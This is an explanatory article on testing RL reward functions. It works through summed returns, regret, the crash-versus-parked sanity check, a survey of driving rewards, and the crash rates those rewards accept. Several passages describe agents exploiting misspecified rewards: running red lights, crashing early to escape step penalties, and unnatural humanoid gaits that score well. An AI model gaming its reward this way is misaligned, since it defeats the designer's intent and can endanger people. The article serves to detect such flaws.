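# Testing reward functions in reinforcement learning: sanity checks and distance metrics

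## How a summed reward ranks behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Engineers have used it to play Go, chess and poker, cool data centres and fine-tune large language models. In each case, somebody first had to supply the reward function, the rule that determines the reward. For a board game, this rule can simply give 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. For a car in traffic or a pump that doses insulin, nobody can look up the correct rule, so a designer lists the things that matter, assigns a number to each, and has the agent maximise the total.

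Testing a reward function means examining the function itself rather than the agent that learns from it. Large language models have begun to write reward functions as computer code, so there are now a great many to test. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such methods on a common benchmark, describes the usual loop, in which a model proposes several reward functions, a learning algorithm trains an agent on each, an evaluator scores the results, and the model revises its proposals. Reward functions written by people and by models can both go wrong when rewards are added together.

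### States, actions and returns

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. For example, a car might approach a junction over three steps of a few seconds each. The *state* is the problem's full description of one moment, in this case the car's position, its speed and the colour of the traffic light. An *action* is a choice the agent can make, such as holding speed or braking. After each action the world moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action (this is what "Markov" means). One complete run, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, s₃, is a *trajectory*, written τ. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy "brake whenever the light is red" gives braking a probability of 1 in every state with a red light.

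The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns each step a number based on the state, the action and the next state. Suppose the car's designer gives 1 to a step at the speed limit, 0 to a slower step, and −1 to a step that enters the junction on red.

Adding up the steps gives the *return* of the trajectory:

G(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 counts for 1 now, 0.5 one step later and 0.25 the step after that. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum, which is the natural choice for a drive that has an end.

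A policy can produce different trajectories, since the light may be red or green. Its score is therefore the *expected return*, J(π) = E[G(τ)], the probability-weighted average of the returns of all the trajectories it might produce. Nobody can observe J directly, but the mean return of a sample of runs is an unbiased estimate of it (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*).

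### A ranking that nobody wrote down

Now let the light be red as the car approaches, and let it turn green just before the third step. To stop in time the car must start braking at once. Two drives are possible:

| Drive | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for the light | brakes: 0 | waits: 0 | pulls away on green: 0 | 0 |
| Runs the light | holds speed: 1 | enters on red: −1 | holds speed: 1 | 1 |

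Each of the designer's three lines is reasonable on its own. Cruising at the limit is better than standing still, which is better than running a red light. But the summed reward ranks running the light highest, because the two ordinary steps around it add more reward than the offence subtracts.

The summed reward also ranks policies wrongly. Suppose the light is red half the time, and the car earns a return of 3 when it drives through on green. The policy that never brakes then has an expected return of J = ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, while the policy that stops on red has J = ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5.

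A larger penalty would fix this, but the size needed depends on how many steps a stop takes, which is not specified in the reward. With three steps, the penalty must exceed 2. If the designer divides the same few seconds into six shorter steps, the stop forfeits six small rewards instead of three, and the penalty must exceed 5.

Experts make this mistake too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched practitioners design rewards for a small grid world in which an agent must find food and water. The practitioners typically judged each state and action by itself, although learning algorithms optimise the cumulative sum of rewards. Knox says in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture that draws on the study, that 83% of the experts worked this way. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for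 being both, and values in between for the mixed cases. This orders individual states sensibly, but the ordering doesn't determine which behaviour earns the highest total. Of the experts, 53% submitted rewards whose optimal policies did badly when food and water lay far apart.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) formally states the general fact behind the example: a reward function and a discount factor together order all trajectories that share a start state, with τ_A at least as good as τ_B exactly when G(τ_A) ≥ G(τ_B). Expected return orders probability distributions over trajectories in the same way, and so it orders policies. The ordering is complete, so it includes runs the designer never imagined, and changing a single number may rearrange it.

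Some changes do leave it alone. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number alters no comparison. Adding the same number to every step looks just as harmless, and is not. Take a grid world that pays −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. The return is then minus the travel time, so a route of five steps (−5) beats one of nine (−9). Add 2 to every step and the returns become 5 and 9, which puts the longer route ahead. A constant shift is safe only where all trajectories have the same length. (Potential-based shaping, a special kind of added reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged, comes up later.)

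The discount factor γ, like the reward, helps determine how policies rank. Knox gives a minimal example in which an agent circles forever through one of two loops. One loop gives a reward of 1 immediately and then 0; the other gives 0 and then 2. The comparison per circuit is 1 against 2γ, so the best policy changes at γ = 0.5 even though the rewards stay the same. In practice there are two discount factors. One belongs to the problem and defines the true return. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm and is usually lower, which makes training more stable but changes the objective being optimised, sometimes substantially. Autonomous driving often uses steps of a tenth of a second. At γ = 0.99, a reward 46 seconds ahead then keeps about 1% of its weight, so a collision a minute away barely affects the return.

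Every reward function ranks behaviour, but Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some orderings over policies, and some over trajectories, fit no reward function that depends only on the current step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a counterexample with two states. The designer accepts only one policy, which takes the second action in the first state and the first action in the second state. That policy never reaches the second state, so a policy that differs only there collects the same rewards, whatever numbers the designer chooses. This failure matters little because it concerns behaviour that never happens. A more serious one arises when a designer would forgive one late braking but not two. The state must then record the first late braking, or both will earn the same reward. A wrong ranking may therefore come from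 the state description, in which case adjusting the rewards will not fix it.

### Regret

A reversed pair shows that something is wrong, but not how much it matters. To measure that, an analyst needs a second reward function, the *ground-truth reward*, which they take as correct and use as the standard for others. In the junction example, let the ground-truth reward be the designer's reward, except that entering on red now carries a penalty of 10.

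The drive that runs the light then returns 1 − 10 + 1 = −8. The policy that never brakes has an expected return of ½ × (−8) + ½ × 3 = −2.5, and the policy that stops still has 1.5. A designer who uses the original reward to choose between the two picks the one that never brakes. The *regret* of that choice is the ground-truth return it loses, which is 1.5 − (−2.5) = 4.

Whether a regret of 4 is large depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every ground-truth reward would double the regret without changing how the policies rank. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides regret by the difference between the best and worst expected returns available. The worst policy at the junction crawls through every light, earning 0 on green and −10 on red, for an average of −5. The best policy averages 1.5, so the range is 6.5 and the regret is 62% of it. *STARC* defines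 regret for any pair of policies that the substitute reward ranks in the wrong order. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines it more narrowly, as the return lost under one reward by following the policy that is optimal for the other.

A reward can depart from the ground truth and still cause no regret of this kind. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a robot cleaning a house of three rooms, each truly worth 1. A reward that counts the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen never ranks a worse set of rooms strictly above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic does, because it scores the attic at 1 and the other two rooms together at 0, when their true values are 1 and 2. Omitting the kitchen is harmless only if the robot has a finite list of policies. If every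 randomised policy is allowed, two rewards that never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders must either rank all policies identically or include one that gives every policy the same value. An imperfect reward therefore normally misranks some policies, and the size of these errors is what matters.

### Testing the ranking without the learner

The returns came from adding three numbers, so they don't depend on a learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues conclude that a perfect optimiser is only as good as the quantity it optimises. At the junction, better training makes the outcome worse, because a stronger algorithm is more likely to find the policy that never brakes. A weaker one may miss that policy and produce a car that looks safe.

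It helps to evaluate a reward function separately from the policy trained on it. The common alternative, the rollout test, trains a policy on the reward and judges the reward by what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues note that a bad result can then mean either that the reward does not match what people want or that the training failed to optimise it.

The computation needed to train policies is another reason to judge rewards by how they rank stored trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, ranked 500 stored trajectories with each candidate reward. They used simulators of a pandemic, diabetes treatment and motorway traffic, where training any policy is computationally demanding and finding an optimal one is intractable. This method also tests more of the ranking, because a trained policy shows only which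 behaviour ranks near the top. However, the stored trajectories have to be varied. Here they came from successive stages of training a policy on the ground-truth reward, so the method avoided repeated training but still required some.

### What to compare the ranking with

A ranking can be right or wrong only by some standard. Existing tests use three standards, and a reward can meet one while failing another.

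One way to test a reward function is to compare it with another, normally a ground-truth reward. The comparison can be exact, and it lets the tester calculate regret. But Gleave and colleagues note that a ground-truth reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. A designer who had one would use it. In a benchmark, someone has chosen which reward to treat as the ground truth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, take two ground-truth rewards for the same pandemic simulator. One weighs the strictness of lockdowns against infections, while the other favours strict and steady lockdowns even when infections are low. Agreement with either is little evidence of which one a government ought to want.

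An *outcome metric* directly measures what the designer wants and is kept separate from the reward. Booth and colleagues give the simplest example, a score of 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Agents learn poorly from such a rare signal, so designers usually replace it with a reward given at every step, which can then stop matching the outcome metric. In Lunar Lander, for example, a standard exercise in which a craft must land between two flags, the reward is a weighted sum of eight features. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, instead judged the trained agents by the share of landings with at least one leg on the pad.

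Metrics also need scrutiny. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) turn the aims of a drive into measurable quantities, including trip time in seconds and cost in dollars. They suggest measuring collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, but an emergency stop that prevents a collision would also produce a peak.

The remaining standard is a person's judgement of which behaviour is better. Shi and Knox use this standard when they define a human-aligned reward function as one that keeps a given preference ordering over trajectories. Such judgements can contradict a benchmark's own reward. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors rated videos of simulated humanoids that had learned to walk or crawl. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all 9 unnatural. Only two people rated the videos,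 but hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place also earned a comparable reward, so the fault lies in the reward and not in an accident of training.

People also judge some qualities more consistently than others. The same two raters agreed closely on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but much less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). Force is also hard to see on video. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Human judgement is most dependable when the difference between two runs is obvious, as when one drive ends in a crash and in the other the car stays parked, and one such pair is enough to expose a reversed ranking.

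## Testing pairs of outcomes: does the reward prefer a crash to staying parked?

Almost anyone can say that a drive ending in a crash is worse than leaving the car parked, though few could say whether the crash deserves a reward of −50 or −5,000. In a 2021 preprint, Knox and colleagues used easy judgements like this to test reward functions. They published the test in a journal in 2023 as one of eight sanity checks. In a later lecture, Knox called it the most powerful method he knew of for finding a misaligned reward.

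The tester chooses two trajectories whose order nobody disputes, estimates the return of each by hand, and checks that the returns come out in the same order. With ≺ meaning "is worse than", the condition is

τ_A ≺ τ_B ⟺ G(τ_A) < G(τ_B)

People supply the left side and the reward function supplies the right.

Knox and colleagues use the same pair of driving trajectories throughout. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They presume that, in ordinary circumstances, any reasonable group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car to a certain collision. In a toy version from Knox's lecture, a car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for a crash on the fifth. The drive that ends in a crash has a return of 3 and the parked car has a return of 0, so the reward ranks the crash higher.

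### Why a rough trajectory is enough

A drive contains thousands of small steering and pedal movements, but most driving rewards depend on only a few facts about the drive, such as the distance covered, the speed, the time taken and whether the car crashed. Anyone who knows these facts can estimate the return without writing out the states and actions.

Knox and colleagues assume that the crash drive incurs no avoidable penalties before the crash and earns the best available value of each positive term. These assumptions favour the crash drive, since a clumsier one would earn less before the collision. They are reasonable because the test needs only one crash that outranks parking, and a learning algorithm searches for drives with high returns. Knox and colleagues use a route length of 1 km when a paper gives too little information to estimate it.

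The tester still has to state the assumptions behind the totals. Route length and speed determine how long the drive lasts, and the duration of a time step determines how many rewards the car collects in that time. The time limit determines how long a parked car keeps collecting rewards. The termination rule specifies which events end an episode (one run of the task), and so whether the car can still collect rewards after a crash. Published papers often omit these details. Of the ten that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one gave its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and step duration in full.

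Sometimes the missing detail does not change the result. One reward for motorway driving gives up to 1 per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, but the paper's first author did not know how much simulated time a step represented. Knox and colleagues assumed a thirtieth of a second, which gives the drive that ends in a crash a return of about 670, compared with 0 for a car that stays off the road. The return for the drive that crashes would fall below 0 only if a step lasted almost three seconds.

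### The CARLA reward in full

CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving. The paper that introduced it, *CARLA* (2017), trained a reinforcement learning agent with this reward:

r = 1000 Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

Here Δd is the distance gained towards the goal during the step, in kilometres, and Δv is the change in speed, in km/h. Δc is the change in collision damage. Δs and Δo are the changes in the fraction of the car that overlaps the pavement and the opposite lane, respectively.

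Because every term is a change, the intermediate values cancel when the steps are added. A car that accelerates from rest to 60 km/h, slows to 20 and returns to 60 has gained 60 km/h in total. The return therefore depends only on how the car starts and ends, not on the step duration.

Knox and colleagues assume a route of 1 km and a final speed of 60 km/h. In the crash, the car leaves its lane completely and suffers total damage, which they score as 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

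| Term | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Speed gained | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Collision damage | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving the lane | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Return (γ = 1) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

The penalty for crashing the car is equal in size to the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress, and the penalty for leaving the lane is 100,000 times larger than the crash penalty.

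The figure of 0.00002 depends on how one reads the paper, which gives no range for damage. The *Measurements* page of CARLA's documentation gives collision intensity in kg·m/s. On that scale, a 1,500 kg car that hits a wall at 60 km/h would register about 25,000, and the penalty for the crash would be 0.5. The documentation also indicates that versions before 0.8.0 did not use SI units. If they measured in centimetres, the penalty would be 50. The crash drive would still return about 450, so the verdict is the same on either reading.

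The order is also wrong on other routes, because driving half of any route earns a positive reward. To correct the order on this route, the penalty must exceed 501 for a crash at the halfway point and about 1,000 for a crash just short of the destination. A longer route requires a larger penalty.

The calculation also casts doubt on an explanation in *CARLA*. The agent hit pedestrians less often than it hit cars or fixed objects, and *CARLA* suggests that the large negative reward for hitting pedestrians could be the reason. But the reward equation has no separate term for pedestrians. Most of the reward lost in a crash comes from the termination rule, which ends the training episode and forfeits the reward for the rest of the route. Crashing therefore lowers the total reward for a car that could otherwise arrive, but the rule doesn't make a crash score lower than staying parked.

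### When parking is too expensive

In CARLA, the drive that ends in a crash scores higher because progress earns so much. A reward can also fail this test because it punishes standing still. Knox and colleagues found an example in a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues on a driving system that plans at two levels. The system's reward gives 100 for reaching the goal and −50 for crashing or running out of time. Each second, the car also loses 1 for every metre per second of difference between its speed and the desired speed, gains up to 7.5 for keeping its distance from other vehicles, and loses up to 1 for covering little ground.

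Suppose the route is 1 km, the desired speed is 60 km/h (16.67 m/s) and no other vehicle is near. The drive that ends in a crash lasts 30 seconds. It gains 225 for keeping its distance, loses 0.2 for the ground it covers and loses 50 for the crash, for a return of 174.8. The parked car gets −16.67 − 1 + 7.5 = −10.17 each second until the time limit of 360 seconds, then loses another 50 for running out of time, for a return of −3,711.2. The designers would have to raise the crash penalty from 50 to more than 3,900 to give the crash a lower return than parking.

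However, this result depends on the desired speed staying at 60 km/h, and the agent sets that speed itself, with actions that raise or lower it by a fixed percentage. A parked agent could lower it almost to zero. It would then earn about 6.5 per second, and its return would approach 360 × 6.5 − 50 = 2,290. This is more than the crash drive earns, so the reward would correctly rank staying parked above crashing. But it would also rank staying parked above completing the trip, which earns 549.6. Knox and colleagues expected that readers who tried other assumptions would find the same qualitative results, but for this reward, letting the agent lower the desired speed changes them.

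### The survey of driving rewards

These calculations come from a survey of 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. Knox and colleagues included every one they could find in leading robotics and machine learning venues when the survey began, and added some from respected autonomous driving venues. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 to study closely and wrote to the authors for missing details. Collisions appear to be impossible in one of the ten tasks, which leaves nine rewards to test.

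| Driving task | Penalty for the crash itself | Crashes halfway | Stays parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving (CARLA) | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 |
| City driving (CIRL) | 100 | 16,900 | 0 |
| City driving, two-level planner | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 |
| City driving, computed target speed | 1 | 599 | 25 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 |
| Motorway with overtaking | 10 | about 670 | 0 |
| Racing game | none | 532,980 | 0 |
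| Junction | 10 | −10.1 | −1 |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | about 2,330 | about −2,340 | −120 |

Each reward has its own scale, so only the last two figures in each row can be compared with each other. For LeTS-Drive, Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71, but the terms they list add up to about −2,340. The two outcomes rank in the same order with either figure.

Seven of the nine rewards rank the crash above staying parked. All seven let a car build up positive reward while it drives, and the crash penalty is too small to cancel it. The two that pass, the junction and crowd rewards, give nothing for movement. They subtract a little for every step and a lot for a collision.

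The racing game perhaps shouldn't count because nobody is hurt in it, but the result without it is still six of eight. The sample is small, and all ten papers date from 2017 to 2020. Knox and colleagues did not calculate returns for the other nine publications, but they expected from reading them that a similar proportion would fail.

The same reward terms are still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, lists collision penalties, speed control and distance from the lane centre among the most frequent. Whether a reward with these terms fails the test depends on their weights, so we can't tell from the list how many newer rewards would fail. Some designers also add a small bonus for every step without a collision, which a parked car would receive too.

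### Time limits and termination

Both rewards that pass do so partly because of a time limit. In the junction task, a parked car loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds and the episode stops after 20 seconds, so the car's return is −1. With a limit longer than 202 seconds, the parked car would lose more than 10.1 and the crash would rank higher. In the crowd task, a parked car loses 1 per second and the limit is 120 seconds. Without a limit, the parked car's return would fall below the crash drive's after about 39 minutes.

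Perhaps these limits should not count, since Knox and colleagues suspect that most of them exist to make training feasible and are not part of the task. In the crowd task, running out of time is not officially a terminal event, and the designers exclude runs that reach the limit from part of the training. A tester who relies on such a limit should check that the car could not stay parked for longer in actual use.

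A termination rule can also turn a pass into a failure. The reward with a computed target speed gives a stationary car 0.25 per step, or 2.5 per second. An episode ends if the car stands still for no good reason. Knox and colleagues assume that this happens after ten seconds, so the parked car's return is 25. Without the rule, a car parked for four minutes would earn more than the 599 earned by the drive that ends in a crash, and the reward would pass the test.

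When every step carries a negative reward, an agent can avoid the remaining penalties by crashing early. The *Rewards* page in the documentation of highway-env, another driving simulator, forbids negative rewards for this reason. The same page states that shifting all rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but that doesn't hold here because an early crash shortens the episode. Positive rewards remove the incentive to crash early, but they don't guarantee that the reward function passes the test. In CARLA, the drive that ends in a crash outranks staying parked because it collects positive rewards along the way.

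### What discounting does to the comparison

All the returns so far are undiscounted sums of rewards. Knox and colleagues left out discounting because the standard textbook treats this as correct for tasks that end. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same convention and adds that nobody has established fixed discounting as a suitable model of human preferences. Knox goes further in his lecture and recommends removing discounting from the definition of every task that ends, partly because people don't discount when they evaluate outcomes.

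Nevertheless, nine of the ten papers used a discount factor below 1, usually 0.99. The undiscounted sum tests the task the designer meant to set, while a discounted sum is closer to what the learning algorithm optimises. The two can rank outcomes differently, as they do in Knox's toy drive if the crash penalty is raised from 1 to 5. The undiscounted return for the crash is then 4 − 5 = −1, correctly below the 0 for staying parked. With γ = 0.9, the four steps of progress are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, and the penalty, which comes four steps after the first reward, shrinks to 5 × 0.656 = 3.28. The crash then returns 0.16 and ranks above staying parked.

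On a longer drive, discounting reduces the crash penalty to almost nothing. CIRL, a driving system from 2018, uses γ = 0.9 and steps of 0.1 seconds. At 60 km/h, a crash halfway along a 1 km route happens after 30 seconds, or 300 steps, so its penalty is multiplied by 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The speed reward of 60 per step adds up to about 600, nearly all of it from the first few seconds. Measured from the start, the returns for crashing and arriving are both about 600 and differ by less than a billionth. The penalty would have to be about 3 × 10¹⁶ to rank the crash below parking, whereas anything above 17,000 would be enough without discounting.

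The agent can still learn to brake for an obstacle just ahead, because it chooses an action at every step and the penalty still has 35% of its weight one second before impact. But the discounted return gives it almost no reason to decline a drive that will end in a crash half a minute later. To test how a reward treats that decision, a tester should calculate the returns for driving and for staying parked, and report the discount factor and step duration together, because the crash's weight depends on both.

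### How much a failed pair matters

If a reward function fails on a pair, it contradicts a judgement its designers would accept, and a better learning algorithm can't fix that. The failure doesn't prove that a trained car will crash. Under the CARLA reward, arriving safely returns 1,003, so an agent that can do so reliably has no reason to prefer a crash. The error matters when safe arrival isn't an option. A policy that crashes halfway through every trip has an expected return of 501, so anyone who used return to decide whether to send the car out would choose that policy over leaving the car parked.

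Knox and colleagues accept that the test does not measure how serious a flaw is, but they add that a strong human preference between the two trajectories implies a serious one. A more recent reward shows how hard that inference is to make. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) rewarded a driving planner mainly for the percentage of the route it completed. The reward shrinks while the car commits minor violations such as speeding, and a collision subtracts 1 and ends the episode. A crash halfway therefore returns about 49, compared with 0 for staying parked and 100 for a perfect drive, so this reward fails the test.

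Yet on 36 simulated routes the planner had a driving score of 64, while two earlier reinforcement learning planners, Roach and Think2Drive, scored 22 and 7. It also collided with other vehicles far less often than either. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the crash penalty small because an agent crashes often early in training, and a large penalty would punish it for starting to drive. The main deterrent is that a crash ends the episode, so a car that crashes halfway cannot earn the other 50 points.

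Training on more data also contributed to this success. The final planner learned from 300 million samples, 30 times as many as earlier work in CARLA had used. With 10 million samples and each reward at its better training setting, the simple reward led to a score of 38 and Roach's more complex one to 34. The benchmark has the same flaw as the reward. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with each infraction, so a car that crashes halfway can outscore one that never leaves. The experiment shows that a reward can rank a crash above staying parked and still train a comparatively good driver in simulation, but it gives no evidence that the same reward is suitable for deciding whether to drive.

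Passing the pair proves even less. A reward of −1 for a crash and 0 for everything else passes, although it gives the same return to a car that never leaves the garage and one that arrives. Adding the successful drive as a third trajectory exposes this error, because returns should rise from crash to parked to arrival. The junction and crowd rewards rank all three correctly, but they still give driving a higher expected return than parking at crash rates far above those of human drivers, as a calculation with probabilities will show. The junction reward also has terms only for time, collisions and arrival, so it does not depend on how hard the car brakes. A tester would need another pair to detect this, such as a smooth drive and one with hard braking that both arrive safely in the same time, which this reward scores the same.

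## Measuring how much risk the reward accepts

A driving reward can correctly rank a crash below staying parked and arrival above both, yet still favour a policy that crashes on one trip in ten over staying parked. In an example from his lecture, Knox assigns a return of −50 to a crash, 0 to staying parked and 10 to arriving. A policy that arrives on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so an agent that maximises expected return would choose it over staying parked.

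Ranking three outcomes doesn't show how far apart their returns are, and when outcomes are uncertain, those gaps determine which policy has the higher expected return. Knox and colleagues test the gaps by calculating the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Below that rate the reward favours driving, and in this sense it "accepts" the risk.

### The indifference point

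The calculation rests on the continuity axiom, an assumption about rational choice in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory. Under this axiom, if outcome A is worse than B and B is worse than C, there is some probability p, called the *indifference point*, at which a rational agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that yields C with probability p and A otherwise. Expected return always satisfies the axiom because, as p rises from 0 to 1, the gamble's expected return rises continuously from G(A) to G(C) and must equal G(B) at some point.

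For driving, the certain outcome is the parked car and the gamble is the trip:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Knox's three returns give p = 50/60 = 0.83, so his reward favours driving whenever a policy crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

A reward that ranks a crash above staying parked has no indifference point. The CARLA reward returns 501 for the crash, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for a successful trip, which gives a p of about −1. That is not a valid probability, because driving scores higher than parking under this reward even if every trip ends in a crash. Of the nine rewards in the survey, only the junction and crowd rewards, which passed the earlier test, need this calculation.

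The method also works outside driving, wherever an agent can choose between a safe default and a risky alternative. Knox and colleagues suggest a video game in which the player can finish the level with a single action or first try for extra points and risk running out of time.

### From a probability to kilometres per crash

Whether 0.83 is too low depends on the length of a trip, so Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. The trip that ends in the crash adds half a route, because the crash happens halfway:

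km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

The junction reward comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing junctions where the view may be blocked. It subtracts 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the far side. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes four seconds and covers six lane widths, or about 0.02 km. Success then returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and a car that stays parked until the 20-second limit returns −1:

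−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

p = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835

This is about five successes per crash, or (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 ≈ 0.11 km per crash. The reward therefore favours driving for any car that averages more than 110 metres between crashes.

The distance depends slightly on the time limit. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds where the view was blocked, which raises the penalty for a parked car from 1 to 3 and lowers the distance to about 50 metres. If declining the trip carried no penalty, the distance would be about 260 metres.

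A designer can also start from a tolerable crash rate and calculate the penalty it requires. Suppose the car may crash once per 100,000 km. That is 5 million crossings of 0.02 km, and each successful one returns 1.8 more than staying parked. To balance these gains, a crash must return 9 million less than staying parked, so the penalty has to be about 9 million, not 10. The penalty is this large because the reward gives a full point for every 20 metres. With the same returns on a 1 km trip, a penalty of about 180,000 would be enough. A designer who copies a penalty to a task with a different route length therefore changes the accepted risk per kilometre, even if the reward stays the same.

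The crowd reward, from LeTS-Drive, is the stricter of the two. Its collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed at impact in metres per second. Knox and colleagues assume an impact at the car's mean speed of 1.35 m/s, about walking pace. On a 40-metre route, they get p = 0.9617 and 1.02 km per crash. They misprinted the crash return as −515.71, which leaves out the speed term and would give p = 0.82 and only 0.2 km. The full return of about −2,342 reproduces their published p and distance, so the misprint does not affect the 1.02 km figure.

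The assumed speed matters more than the misprint. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the same collision penalty for a planner with a top speed of 6 m/s. The penalty for an impact at that speed would be 36,500, and an agent maximizing the LeTS-Drive reward would then accept one crash in about 16 km.

### The comparison with human drivers

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with the crash rates of American drivers. Under all nine rewards, a policy that crashed as often as a legally drunk 16- to 17-year-old would still score higher by driving than by not driving. Even under the strictest reward, LeTS-Drive, the same would be true of a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimate that teenager would.

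The figures for sober and drunk drivers combined come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). It estimates the number of drivers in police-reported crashes in 2014 and 2015 from a national sample of crash reports, and the distance driven from a national survey of drivers. It then divides the first by the second. For ages 16 to 17, the result is 1,432 crashes per 100 million miles, or one per 112,000 km.

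| Reward or driver | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|
| Junction reward | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive reward | 1.02 |
| Drunk drivers aged 16–17 | about 3,000 |
| Drivers aged 16–17 | 112,000 |
| Drivers aged 50–59 | 511,000 |
| Drivers aged 60–69 | 668,000 |

Knox and colleagues describe drivers in their fifties as the safest group, but the foundation's own figures favour those in their sixties.

The figure for the drunk teenager is the least certain. Knox and colleagues had no direct count of such crashes, so they adjusted the rate for all drivers of that age, using an estimate that a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08% multiplies the risk of a crash by 37. Dividing 112,000 km by 37 gives about 3,000 km, which makes the gap to LeTS-Drive nearer 3,000-fold than 2,000-fold.

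Other estimates of the multiplier vary widely. Zador, Krawchuk and Voas (2000) found that at 0.08–0.10% alcohol, the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash was 11.4 to 51.9 times that of a sober driver, depending on age and sex. *The relationship between blood alcohol concentration (BAC), age, and crash risk* reports that alcohol raises the risk for drivers under 21 by more than the separate effects of age and alcohol would predict, so a multiplier averaged over all ages would understate the risk for drunk teenagers. Applying Zador and colleagues' range to the foundation's rate gives 2,200 to 9,900 km per crash for a drunk teenager. The distance per crash that the LeTS-Drive reward accepts is less than 1/2,000 of even the lower figure.

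The comparison also depends on what counts as a crash. Police reports leave out many minor bumps, whereas a simulator registers any contact. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites human rates ranging from one police-reported crash per 800,000 km nationally to one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. An average over all roads is also a harsh standard for a task that consists only of a junction, where hazards are concentrated within a few metres. But the junction reward accepts a crash on about one crossing in six, which is too many even without a national average for comparison.

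### Does a large penalty teach the car not to move?

Designers such as Jaeger and colleagues keep collision penalties small because an agent crashes often early in training. With a penalty of 9 million at the junction, an agent that crashes on one crossing in ten has an expected return of about −900,000, compared with −1 for staying parked. It would correctly learn to stay parked and would then get no practice at driving.

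Cornelisse and colleagues found that small penalties can produce fairly careful driving. Their agents earn 1 for reaching a goal and lose 0.75 for a collision. If a collision ended the trip, p would be 0.43, and driving would beat standing still even for an agent that crashed on more than half its trips. But the episode continues after a collision, so an agent that collides once and still arrives earns 0.25, more than one that never moves. Yet in 10,000 traffic scenes not used in training, only 0.44% of agents collided on average. They could nearly always reach the goal without a collision, and doing so earned more reward.

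An indifference point therefore shows how much risk the reward would accept if no safer way of driving were available, not how often a trained agent will crash. The low crash rate also makes the agents look somewhat safer than they are, because each scene lasts only nine seconds. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that their agents crash about once every 30 minutes, far more often than people do, and even at that rate the reward would favour driving over standing still.

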